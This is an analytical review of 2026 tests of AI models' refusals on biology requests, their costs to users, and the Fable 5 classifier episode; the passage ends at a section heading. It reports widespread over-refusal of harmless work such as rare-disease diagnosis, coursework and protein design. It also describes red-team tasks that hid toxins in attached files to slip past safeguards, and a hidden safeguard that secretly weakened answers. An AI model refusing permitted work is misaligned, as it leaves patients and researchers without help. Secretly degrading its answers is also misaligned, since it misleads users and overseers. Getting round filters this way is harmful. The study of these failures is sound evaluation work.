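In five tests from 2026, refusals of biology requests only partly followed the hazard. The strictest models refused openly dangerous requests much more often than harmless ones. But some also refused a lot of harmless protein design, medical diagnosis and coursework, and most models missed many dangers hidden in data files.

All five tests predate August 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier. Two covered Claude Fable 5 with the old classifier, which Anthropic had deliberately set to block most biology. The other three covered earlier Claude models and models from other companies.

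### Openly dangerous requests

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorted 542 prompts into three groups by risk. The most dangerous group has 249 requests for rare knowledge that could help cause a catastrophe, such as how to get round the screening of DNA orders. Another 149 prompts concern dual-use research, which the researchers would open only to verified scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless, but 60 are close to the boundary because they are requests for general or well-known information about risky subjects such as virology and the history of bioweapons. Experts wrote all the prompts by hand, and the team ran each one ten times on 52 models between April and early July.

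Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest model, refusing 96.4% of the dangerous and dual-use prompts and 23.7% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 95.5% and 21.3%. Most of the 52 models refused less than 2% of the harmless prompts, but many also answered most of the dangerous ones. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open Chinese model, refused only 5.6% of the dangerous prompts.

The strict models therefore refused much more often as the danger rose, and the harmless prompts they refused were mostly near the boundary. If we count a prompt as refused when the model refused it in at least seven of ten runs, Sonnet 4.6 refused 23 of the 60 harmless prompts near the boundary (38%) and 10 of the other 84 harmless prompts (12%). Opus 4.7 refused 21 (35%) and 7 (8%).

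We would expect this from a safeguard that estimates hazard with some error, since close cases are the easiest to get wrong. But we would also expect it from one that reacts to topic, because the boundary prompts are about pathogens and weapons. The dangerous prompts also tend to be longer and more practical than the harmless ones, so their form may explain some of the difference in refusals.

By the seven-in-ten standard, most models refused none of 12 highly dangerous prompts on a theme that the researchers withheld for safety. Sonnet 4.6 refused only six. This suggests that refusals do not reliably follow the hazard. A safeguard trained to recognise known dangerous subjects may miss a danger that its developer did not think to include.

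A repeat test suggests that a developer can increase refusals of dangerous requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Between May and July 2, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous and dual-use prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Nearly all its refusals in July were classifier blocks, compared with none in May. Google had apparently added or tightened a filter, with little effect on ordinary biology questions, at least on these 144.

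The three groups rank requests by how dangerous the information is, not by uplift. By the seven-in-ten standard, DeepSeek-V3.1 did not refuse 379 of the 398 dangerous and dual-use prompts. If its answers were as good as Claude's, a refusal by Claude would keep little from a determined user. Marshall and colleagues did not grade answer quality, so we don't know how much protection each refusal provided.

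### The same task with a different protein

For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in the protein, and ran them five times on 19 models in May. The harmless version names a human protein with no biosecurity warning. The borderline version names a protein from a pathogen that requires a high-containment laboratory or is on the World Health Organization's priority list. The dual-use version names a toxin, or a protein from an organism that requires the highest containment or is on the US list of select agents (pathogens and toxins under special legal controls).

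On average, the models refused 20.0% of the harmless versions, 33.6% of the borderline ones and 41.8% of the dual-use ones, but the rates varied very widely between models. The table shows the rates for seven models, along with their refusal rates on 15 separate requests that were openly harmful.

| Model | All three versions | Harmless | Dual-use | Openly harmful | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
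| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.00 |

Youden's J is the refusal rate for the dual-use versions minus the rate for the harmless ones. A model that refused every dual-use version and no harmless ones would score 1, and a model that refused both equally often would score 0.

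Kimi K2.6 ranked first by raw refusal rate, but it refused nearly everything and so barely distinguished a human protein from a toxin. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by raw rate and first by J. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, refusals of harmless tasks more than doubled, while refusals of dual-use tasks were already at 100% and could not rise. The higher overall rate was therefore not a sign of greater safety, at least on these prompts.

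However, J has a weakness as a measure of how well refusals follow hazard. The dual-use label depends on the protein, not on what the user wants to do with it, so a model can get a high J by reacting to dangerous topics. One dual-use task asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which might be the first step towards an antidote. The published prompt calls the target a "toxin" and a "select agent", so a safeguard could identify the task by those words alone.

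The openly harmful requests are a better guide to hazard. Each asks for practical help to strengthen a harmful property and gives no medical or defensive reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96.0% of these but only 17.0% of the dual-use tasks, which kept a legitimate research context. Its J is only 0.13 for dual-use tasks compared with harmless ones, but 0.92 for openly harmful requests compared with harmless ones. If most of the dual-use tasks are reasonable research, Gemini may have followed the hazard about as well as Grok did. The test has only 15 openly harmful prompts, though, so it can't show how either model would handle subtler ones.

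Refusal rates also varied with the kind of task, even for harmless human proteins. Anthropic's four models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure, 33.9% of requests to design a binder, and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. They refused every request to make a protein more stable, but there were only three such prompts.

Weidener and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's safeguards respond to how directly someone could use the output to cause harm. They ranked the eight kinds of task by this measure before the test, and the published refusal rates follow the ranking fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.88. (The paper gives 0.976, which doesn't match its own figures.) But the designs were for a harmless human protein, so even the most directly usable ones presumably posed little hazard, and the pattern looks more like a response to the task frame.

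Other developers' models had different patterns. Across all three versions, GPT-5.5 refused 97% of requests to write scripts for analysing biological data, compared with 57% of requests to predict structures. When the protein came from a borderline pathogen, Anthropic's models refused only 35.0% of scripting requests but 100% of every other kind. If both companies' safeguards were measuring the same hazard, their refusal rates should rank the tasks more similarly.

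### Hazards hidden in attached files

At first sight, another test suggests that models refuse more often when the hazard is lower. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in 16 configurations, each combining a model with software that lets it work as an agent. It gave every configuration 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 red-team tasks, which are invented scenarios with a biosecurity hazard. The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the red-team tasks, and nearly all of them refused the routine tasks more often.

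The researchers wrote the red-team tasks to look ordinary. In the published example, a user asks for help producing and purifying "the protein in the FASTA file", a common format for sequences. The user doesn't say what the protein is, so the agent has to open the file and analyse the sequence to discover that it is a toxin. The routine tasks, by contrast, often contain alarming words. In the published example, a user asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as researchers developing an antivenom might.

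The test therefore compares harmless tasks that can look dangerous with dangerous tasks that look harmless. A safeguard that reacted to the visible text would do badly on both, which is roughly what happened. The strict models did much better on BioTIER, which covers openly dangerous requests, so we can't conclude that these models would refuse a harmless request more readily than an openly dangerous one.

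The reversal also doesn't show whether an agent failed to refuse because it ignores hazard or because it can't recognise a toxin from its sequence. A filter that never examines the file can't recognise the toxin at all. The results show that hiding a hazard in a file can get it past the safeguards, which is a serious weakness but a different problem from over-refusal.

Not every refusal of a routine task is an over-refusal. Wintermute and colleagues say that these tasks are not perfectly safe and that a cautious developer might refuse some of them. But all the methods come from published research, so a developer who refuses them is applying a stricter standard than the journals that published them.

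In most configurations, classifiers blocked more requests than the models themselves refused. For example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, and the model refused another 4%. Because a blocked request never reaches the model, we can't tell how many of the blocked tasks GPT-5.5 would have attempted.

The researchers argue that visible text triggered refusals in both sets of tasks, because configurations that refused more routine tasks also refused more red-team tasks (a correlation of 0.91). The correlation is weak evidence by itself, since a company that sets a low threshold for blocking will refuse more tasks of every kind, whatever its classifier responds to. The design of the tasks is better evidence, because the most obvious hazards were not in the text and the safeguards mostly missed them.

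To see whether reasoning would help, the researchers also told the agents that a task might raise a biosecurity concern and asked them to accept or refuse it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the red-team tasks, compared with 13% when they were asked only to do the work. But in one configuration, GPT-5.5 also refused 20% of the routine tasks, in addition to the 40% that the filter blocked. Asking a model to look for danger seems to have made it more likely to refuse tasks in general, with only a small gain in finding real hazards. The estimate is very uncertain because the filters blocked so many requests.

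### Exam questions and rare diseases

Exam questions are useful for testing over-refusal because their answers give practically no uplift. Anyone can find them in a textbook. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, ran Fable 5 on eight sets of medical and biological questions in July, after its return from suspension. It refused questions in six of them:

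| Question set | Questions | Refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-disease diagnosis (RareBench) | 1,122 | 1,115 | 99.4% |
| Images of diseased tissue (PathVQA) | 171 | 71 | 41.5% |
| Research abstracts (PubMedQA) | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% |
| Medical licensing questions (MedQA) | 1,273 | 222 | 17.4% |
| Specialist medical questions (MedXpertQA) | 2,450 | 305 | 12.4% |
| Specialist questions with images (MedXpertQA MM) | 400 | 32 | 8.0% |

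It refused none of the questions in two sets about medical scans. GPT-5 and two older Claude models refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any text set, and they refused none of the rare-disease cases.

The refusals have little to do with difficulty. Of the 258 licensing questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, 215 were answered correctly by all three other models. Fable 5 was right on 96.6% of the questions it answered.

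Refusals of biology requests don't follow the hazard either. Of the medical licensing questions that Fable 5 refused, 92.3% came from Step 1 of the US exam, which covers basic science such as physiology and pharmacology. We calculate from the published shares that it refused about 30% of Step 1 questions and about 3% of the later, more clinical ones. A question on how a drug acts on the body is no more dangerous than one on which drug to prescribe, but it sounds more like biology research.

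The rare-disease cases are the most extreme example. Each prompt listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses, and the original wording introduced the model as a support system for a specialist doctor. Okonkwo and colleagues retried the 1,115 refused cases with plainer wording that left out this introduction. Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them (90.7%), so the clinical role was not the main cause of the refusals.

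Refusals did vary with the disease. Fable 5 refused 99.7% of cases from a collection of inherited metabolic disorders, many of them severe childhood diseases. It refused 48.8% of cases from another source, where the ones it answered were mostly autoimmune and rheumatic diseases in adults. Diagnosing a child with a metabolic disorder gives an attacker no obvious help. Refusals were not always consistent within a disease, as Fable 5 answered two cases of Marfan syndrome and refused a third from the same source. The published rates for each source add up to the 1,011 refusals under the plainer wording, so they seem to belong to that run, although the paper assigns them to the original one.

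The researchers could not identify the cause from outside, and they ran each question only once. They were puzzled that Fable 5 refused such ordinary material when Anthropic's launch announcement had given the design of dangerous viruses as its example. The launch classifier was broad, which explains much of this. The refused rare-disease cases returned only a refusal code, as we would expect from a classifier block. The responses to 39 of the 305 refused specialist questions contained substantial clinical reasoning, so the safeguard had apparently stopped those answers partway.

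A smaller test from June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave Fable 5 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. The pseudonymous developer who ran it used the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects. The safeguard blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
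| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The developer emphasises that the safeguard blocked school biology more often than virology. That would be a remarkable reversal of hazard, but 15 questions per subject can't establish it. Between them, the two subjects had four unblocked questions, all in virology. If the subject made no difference, the chance of this would be

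C(15, 4) / C(30, 4) = 1,365 / 27,405 ≈ 0.05

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from n. The opposite result, with all four in school biology, would be just as extreme, so the two-sided probability is about 0.10. This is the result of Fisher's exact test, and it falls short of the usual 5% standard. It is also too favourable to the claim, because the developer noticed this comparison after seeing the results. The first 15 questions in a file are not a random sample of a subject either.

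The evidence for the broader pattern is much stronger. The safeguard blocked 32 of the 45 questions in school biology, chemistry and medicine (71%), almost the same share as in virology (73%). It blocked none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about how long muscles take to restore an energy store after exercise. Even the virology questions were harmless coursework, so a perfect safeguard would have blocked none of these questions.

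Neither test describes how Fable 5.1 or 5.2 behaves. The August rewrite mainly helped with everyday health and educational questions, so it probably helped with these exam questions. The rare-disease cases are less certain, since they resemble specialist genetics more than everyday health.

### Scientists whose purpose was unclear

The best defence of broad blocking is that the hazard of a biology request may depend on facts that the request doesn't reveal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that five of the report's case studies involved biological research that could have aided weapons development, and that the company banned accounts.

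These users were working scientists. In May, one of them asked Claude for help with a grant application for experiments on the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries partly because it could not tell whether their aims were legitimate. It also said that they had got round its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research.

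Writing a grant application is an ordinary task, and chikungunya is a disease the world needs to study. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* notes that developing a vaccine can look much like developing a weapon, and that Anthropic chose to be overly cautious. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation". If investigators with access to an account's activity can't decide what a scientist intends, a classifier is very unlikely to be able to tell from a single request.

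Even a small chance that a project is part of a weapons programme could justify refusing to help, by the same reasoning that justifies a low blocking threshold. This affects what counts as over-refusal, because a developer that blocks such requests might be matching its refusals to the hazard as well as anyone could, even though most of the people it blocks are innocent.

The argument is strong for advanced work with pathogens, but it doesn't extend to the exam questions. Uncertainty about a user's purpose raises the hazard only when the answer could help someone cause harm. An answer about giraffes wouldn't help with a weapon, whatever the user's purpose, and neither would a list of possible diagnoses for a sick child.

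The cases also included evidence besides the topic, since the scientists had evaded regional restrictions and obscured what they were doing, which vaccine researchers normally have no reason to do. Blocking by topic may fail against people who hide their purpose well, because the red-team tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal got past filters without naming a dangerous subject.

The five cases also don't show how common the problem is. In a news story carried by WDBO, Anthropic said that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found. Because the researchers and pathogens are unnamed, outsiders can't judge whether the company was right to stop the work. The cases are a reason to be cautious about some research and to consider who is asking, but they can't show how broad a block on biology requests should be.

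### Topic, task frame or abstract structure

The best explanation for Fable 5's refusals is that its biology classifier covers a much broader range of topics than Opus 4.8's. In the June test, every prompt had the same instruction and multiple-choice format, and only the subject changed. The safeguard blocked most of the life-science and chemistry questions and nothing else. Opus 4.8 answered the same questions. They were no more dangerous when a student asked Fable 5, because its greater capability adds hardly any uplift to a question with a textbook answer.

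The rare-disease cases support this explanation. The wording around the symptoms was the same in every case, but refusals ranged from about half to nearly all depending on where the cases came from. Topic also had a large effect on older Claude models, which refused 43.8% of protein-design tasks with a harmless human protein and 93.1% of the same tasks with a protein from a borderline pathogen. The pathogen proteins might be more hazardous, but it seems unlikely that they made nearly all the tasks too dangerous to answer.

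Task frame comes second, and it seems to matter most in research work. GPT-5.5 answered about 98% or more of the harmless questions in BioTIER but refused 57.9% of the harmless design tasks in RefusalBench, though the two tests used different prompts, which weakens the comparison. Differences in access may also matter. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the harmless design tasks but, oddly, less than 30% of the dangerous and dual-use prompts in BioTIER, perhaps because the two teams reached the model through services with different filters. The differences among Anthropic's refusals of human-protein tasks are better evidence that task frame matters, since topic and access were much more alike.

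None of the five tests varied abstract structure. The closest material is six harmless BioTIER prompts about biosafety rules and oversight, including policies that put review committees in charge of risky research. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each refused three of the six. Sonnet 4.6 also refused five of six prompts on how pathogens evolve, and Opus 4.7 refused four, although that subject doesn't involve rules or delegated adjudication. A dangerous topic is enough to explain both results, without the models reacting to that structure.

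Weidener and colleagues also tried telling the models that the user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work. Sonnet 4.6's refusals of harmless design tasks rose from 41.7% to 61.7%, but the comparison used only 12 harmless prompts and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Claims of authorisation were also associated with more refusals in the cyber defence competition. Even if the effect is real, a user's credentials are not part of the task's structure. The exam questions that Fable 5 blocked contained no rule, no exemption and nobody to decide who qualified, so abstract structure can't have triggered those blocks.

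## What do these refusals cost legitimate users?

How much a wrongful refusal harms a user depends on what the user can do next. When Fable 5 blocked a medical exam question, an older Claude model could usually answer it. An engineer who returns to find that an AI agent stopped halfway through a long job has lost more, although both cases count the same in a refusal rate.

Controlled experiments show how refusals make users feel, but not how they affect users' work. Evidence on that comes from benchmark results, a few well-documented incidents and many individual complaints, mostly from Fable 5's first days.

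### How people react to a refusal

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the US to rate eight chatbot replies each. Each reply responded to a request that sounded neutral but came with a motive for the participant to adopt. For example, someone asking for classic jokes was either a humorist compiling a book or a person looking for jokes that might offend certain groups. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, and they ranged from a flat refusal to full help. The three types in between were a refusal with reasons, an offer of related information, and partial help, which covered the topic in general terms but left out anything the user could act on.

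Participants liked full help best and flat refusals least. Compared with full help, partial help lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the system again by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The motive participants were assigned had very little effect on their ratings. People playing a malicious user also preferred full help, so developers can't use user satisfaction to identify which refusals are mistakes.

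Partial help may look better in this experiment than it would in real use. The researchers defined it as a deliberately vague answer that seems cooperative and doesn't mention that anything is missing. Participants had no real task that depended on the answer and couldn't ask follow-up questions, so they had little reason to notice the gap. Someone with a deadline might prefer a clear refusal because they would know immediately to look elsewhere.

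The frequency of refusals matters too. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the US 18 questions each, with a mix of correct answers, invented wrong answers and, depending on the group, zero, two or four refusals. Some refusals stated only that the AI was unable to answer, and others added a brief reason.

Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. They were happiest with correct answers, but they also preferred wrong answers to refusals, even though they rated the wrong ones as less accurate. Their satisfaction with the refusals was very low:

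| Refusals among 18 replies | No reason given | Brief reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason clearly helped when refusals were rare, but the improvement with four refusals was small enough to be due to chance. The reasons given were that information was missing or conflicting, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when a system treats their request as dangerous. That could easily feel worse, because it implies suspicion. If the pattern carries over, explaining each block would have done little to placate biologists in Fable 5's first weeks, when most of their requests triggered a block.

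That users prefer wrong answers to refusals is also a reason not to equate their dissatisfaction with harm. A confident wrong answer about a drug dose can do far more damage than no answer.

Interviews give a better idea of how a refusal can hurt someone. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 chatbot users and mental health professionals about refusals in mental health support, and interviewed 16 of them. When one user remarked that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice, and he began to worry about what would happen to the information he had shared. Another user felt ashamed. A third was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided that it had been right.

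Survey participants rated example refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, giving them an average of 3.49 for short-term effects and 4.07 for long-term effects. This suggests they expected some of the harm to fade. Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced such a refusal themselves, so the results show what refusals can do to vulnerable people but don't measure how often this happens.

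### Refusals and the user's identity

Some users may get more refusals because of what they reveal about themselves. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports that Claude withheld information more often when a short biography described the user as less educated. The biographies stated this outright, which real users rarely do.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared the effects of stating an identity and writing in a group's dialect. They gave two open models 2,219 unfinished sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English, Singaporean English or standard American English. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black,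 but refusals fell to nearly zero when the user wrote in dialect.

The dialect prompts were also more casual (one opened with "Yo"), so tone might explain part of the effect. The models refused dialect prompts less often, but their answers to them were more negative, especially on politics and religion.

Every user who stated an identity was also a sales executive, so the experiment did not test the effect of occupation. The closest evidence comes from the security and biology tests, where claiming a professional role made some models refuse more often and others less often.

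Other researchers have told models to answer as a particular kind of person. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) reports wide and apparently arbitrary differences in refusals between similar personas. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 15 personas on 16 open models. The models refused 14.67% of requests when given a Black persona, 12.34% with a white one and 4.24% with an able-bodied one. These differences shrank in newer models, and the researchers concluded that earlier work had overestimated the effect of personas. Refusing to rate offensive text while posing as a Black person may be defensible, and it is not the same as refusing to help a Black user.

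Refusing to simulate some personas can spoil research. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) describes an attempt to simulate 627 people answering a survey about abortion stigma. Llama 3.1 8B refused between 8.3% and 10.2% of the personas in each run, while the other models refused none. Llama refused 8.1% of white personas but 75.0% of those in the "Other" race category, which was apparently small. It also refused young, religious and less educated personas more often. Anyone relying on Llama would have lost many of the respondents whose experience of stigma the survey was meant to measure.

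### Fewer than 5% of sessions, but half of health questions

At launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions used the fallback model, averaged over all users. Outside testers found much higher shares in particular fields. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model*, entered 500 commonly searched questions, and 243 went to the fallback model. The table compares this result with Anthropic's figure and with other independent testers' results collected in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

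| What the figure covers | Share blocked or sent to fallback |
|---|---|
| All users' sessions | Under 5% |
| Ten tests of economically useful work | About 8% |
| Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Consumer health questions | 48.6% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These figures are compatible because most sessions have nothing to do with the affected fields. Suppose 6% of sessions concern health, biology or security and half of those trigger a classifier, compared with 1% of all other sessions. The overall rate is

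0.06 × 50% + 0.94 × 1% ≈ 3.9%

which is under 5%, although every second session in the affected fields runs into the safeguard. The average is useful for describing the product as a whole, but it tells a cancer patient almost nothing about what to expect.

In the health test, 88.9% of questions about cancer and 95% of questions containing the word "survive" went to fallback, but none of the questions about treatment did. Adiniaev and colleagues conclude that the classifier was responding to disease vocabulary and the framing of the question, not unsafe intent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, answered 218 of the 243 questions, which is evidence that they were harmless. The exact percentages are less reliable because the researchers took the first 500 questions in alphabetical order, which groups questions by their opening words and so probably favours some types over others.

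An average can also hide repeated blocks on the same person. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* describes Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, who reported that the classifier switched models on the first message of essentially every Claude Code session, even when it was just a greeting. The checks also cover files and stored memory, so material from disease research might have triggered the switch. This is one person's report, but it describes a much more serious problem than an occasional blocked question.

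### Whose work the blocks interrupt

Anthropic's August update mainly helped with health and education, which implies that the launch classifier had been interrupting patients, students and healthcare professionals. The evidence from individual users is weaker but fits this account. For example, a journalist asked "What is protein?" and was downgraded to the weaker model, though the same question worked normally soon afterwards (Understanding AI, *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*).

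The evidence on people who handle offensive or threatening text comes from laboratory tests. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues had models rate how offensive a text is, a task that resembles content moderation. Models refused it 14.68% of the time on average, compared with 1.37% for a task about logical relations between sentences. But the average is misleading, because Llama 2 13B refused 87.36% of the time and the newer Llama 3.2 3B only 0.10%. Translators might face similar refusals, since Llama 3.1 8B refused over a third of the translation requests in an earlier test, but that test didn't involve anyone trying to do a translator's job.

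Researchers who test AI systems have had to change their tools. The UK government's AI Security Institute added an option to its testing software that sends requests blocked by Fable 5 to another model. This fills the gaps in the results, but the score then combines results from two models.

None of these complaints or tests involves someone drafting rules, contracts or games, so a school that can't get help with its attendance policy is still a hypothetical example.

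### A weaker answer or no answer

Falling back to a weaker model after a refusal avoids most of the harm to users when that model can do the task. Vals AI, a testing company, tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 refused, accuracy was 93.18%, the second-best score of any model. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, accuracy fell to 55.56% and the model ranked 94th. Opus 4.8's correct answers to the refused questions account for the whole difference of nearly 38 percentage points.

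The loss is probably larger on long, difficult tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of such work, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself. When the safeguard switched some or all of a task to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. The gap of about five points is only a rough estimate of the switch's effect, because the science tasks that triggered it might have been harder or easier than the rest. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of the test on its own.

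A block can also affect the rest of a conversation. According to Anthropic's help page, the app stays on the weaker model after a switch until the user changes it back. The safeguard may trigger again after that, because the original request is still in the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before retrying. This may take only a minute, but the user has to guess which words to change, and rewording a question about whether someone will survive cancer could easily change its meaning.

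Falling back to weaker models should hurt legitimate users less as those models improve. By August, Anthropic was sending blocked biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

### One blocked step in an agent's work

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and a block on any of them can stop it. If each step has a probability q of a wrongful block and the blocks are independent, the chance of at least one in n steps is

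1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each step has a 0.5% chance of being blocked, a 100-step task has about a 39% chance of being blocked at least once. In practice, blocks cluster in certain subjects, so fewer tasks would fail at the same average rate, but those that did would hit several blocks each. In Liu's test of prompt-injection detectors, false alarms on under a third of tool outputs stopped well over half of the tasks.

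Developers can reduce the damage by setting up automatic fallback to another model, but according to Anthropic's developer documentation, some categories of refusal have no recommended fallback model, so the refusal stands. Anthropic also warns that even with a fallback configured, the step still ends in a refusal if the fallback model is overloaded or the customer has reached its usage limit. An agent running overnight could therefore stop on a harmless step with nobody there to restart it.

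A person who is present can see that a request was blocked and try something else, but an agent needs instructions in advance for what to do. A developer who has never had a harmless request blocked may not think to write them.

### The hidden limits on Fable 5

Fable 5 launched with one safeguard that gave users no notice. When the safeguard detected work on developing frontier language models, such as building systems to train them, it let the model answer but made it less effective. Anthropic disclosed this in the 319-page system card. The passage, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists several methods, including changing the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activations.

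Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. As with the figure for sessions, the average understates the effect on those organisations. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened responses to roughly 30% of their requests (0.03 / 0.1). Large AI developers probably send far more than average, so the real share would be lower.

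AI researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes both critics of Anthropic and people who usually agree with it on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the measure "secret sabotage". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible filters, though they were frustrating, and mainly criticizes the hidden one.

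A researcher who gets a visible block knows to use another model, but one who gets a secretly weakened answer may spend days looking for a fault in their own code, or publish a comparison that underrates the model. Secret weakening also harms people whose answers were never weakened, because they can no longer be sure that a poor answer is the best the model can do.

Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement. Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one for ways round it, so a visible one has to be more robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard could also have a narrower target and produce very few false positives. Anthropic said this had been the wrong tradeoff and apologised. Flagged requests would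 now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and a spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

Anthropic was right to change course, even though false positives increased. A user who can see a false positive usually loses some time and gets a somewhat weaker answer, while a hidden false positive can corrupt results that other people rely on. The increase may have been brief, because by September Anthropic listed this classifier among those with the lowest false positive rates.

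The episode also casts doubt on the popularity of partial help in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Participants were fairly happy with vague answers that concealed what they left out, but Fable 5's users were furious when they learned that a developer planned to do something similar on purpose.

There is less evidence that blocks drive customers away. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions. His account is plausible, but it comes from a single business that benefits when customers use several models.

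### Defenders and attackers

Many security experts worry that restricting AI models hurts defenders more than attackers. In June, dozens of them signed an open letter against the government order that had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. They argued that the order could slow the people trying to fix software flaws before hackers exploit them, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*.

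Defenders gain a lot from strong models. Mozilla identified 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser with Claude Mythos Preview. Earlier work with Opus 4.6 had helped find 22 security-sensitive bugs. The two searches covered different versions of the browser and may have involved different amounts of effort, so the numbers are not a fair comparison of the models. Because Mozilla had access to Mythos Preview, which is restricted, its results show how valuable access can be, but not how much refusals have hindered anyone.

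The argument also has to account for what attackers lose, since a classifier that blocks exploit writing forces them to use a weaker model. Defenders can use the same weaker models. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models such as the Chinese Kimi K2.7 could also do the kind of work in the Amazon report, so blocking that work takes very little capability from either side.

Defenders would be at a disadvantage if switching models were harder for them than for attackers, and there are good reasons to think it sometimes is. A bank may forbid its staff to send code to a foreign model or one with its safeguards removed, but criminals don't have to follow such rules. Attackers are also more willing to spend time on jailbreaks, and they can choose when to attack, whereas a security team responding to an incident doesn't have time to keep rewording a request. In the cyber defence competition, which came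 closest to these conditions, models refused about one in eight of the teams' requests, but that rate doesn't show whether the refusals caused any team to lose a system.

Safeguards can also favour defenders, since attackers could not simply sign up for Mythos 5. However, most defenders could not either at launch, so the disadvantage fell mainly on ordinary security teams.

The case against blocking is strongest for routine defensive work. Blocking debugging, or a search for flaws that any scanner can find, slows defenders and barely hinders attackers. The case is much weaker for building exploits with the most capable models, because a block can deny an attacker something that no other tool provides.

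## Do life-science review rules judge the material, the experiment or the purpose?

Governments had rules for dangerous research long before AI companies trained classifiers to block it. Much of biology and chemistry is dual use, meaning it can be used to help or to harm, so regulators face much the same difficulty as AI developers.

Regulators have defined dangerous work by its material, activity or purpose, and most policies combine at least two of these. Until recently, a US research project that met the definition of dangerous work went to a committee, which could let it continue with safeguards.

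### Lists of materials

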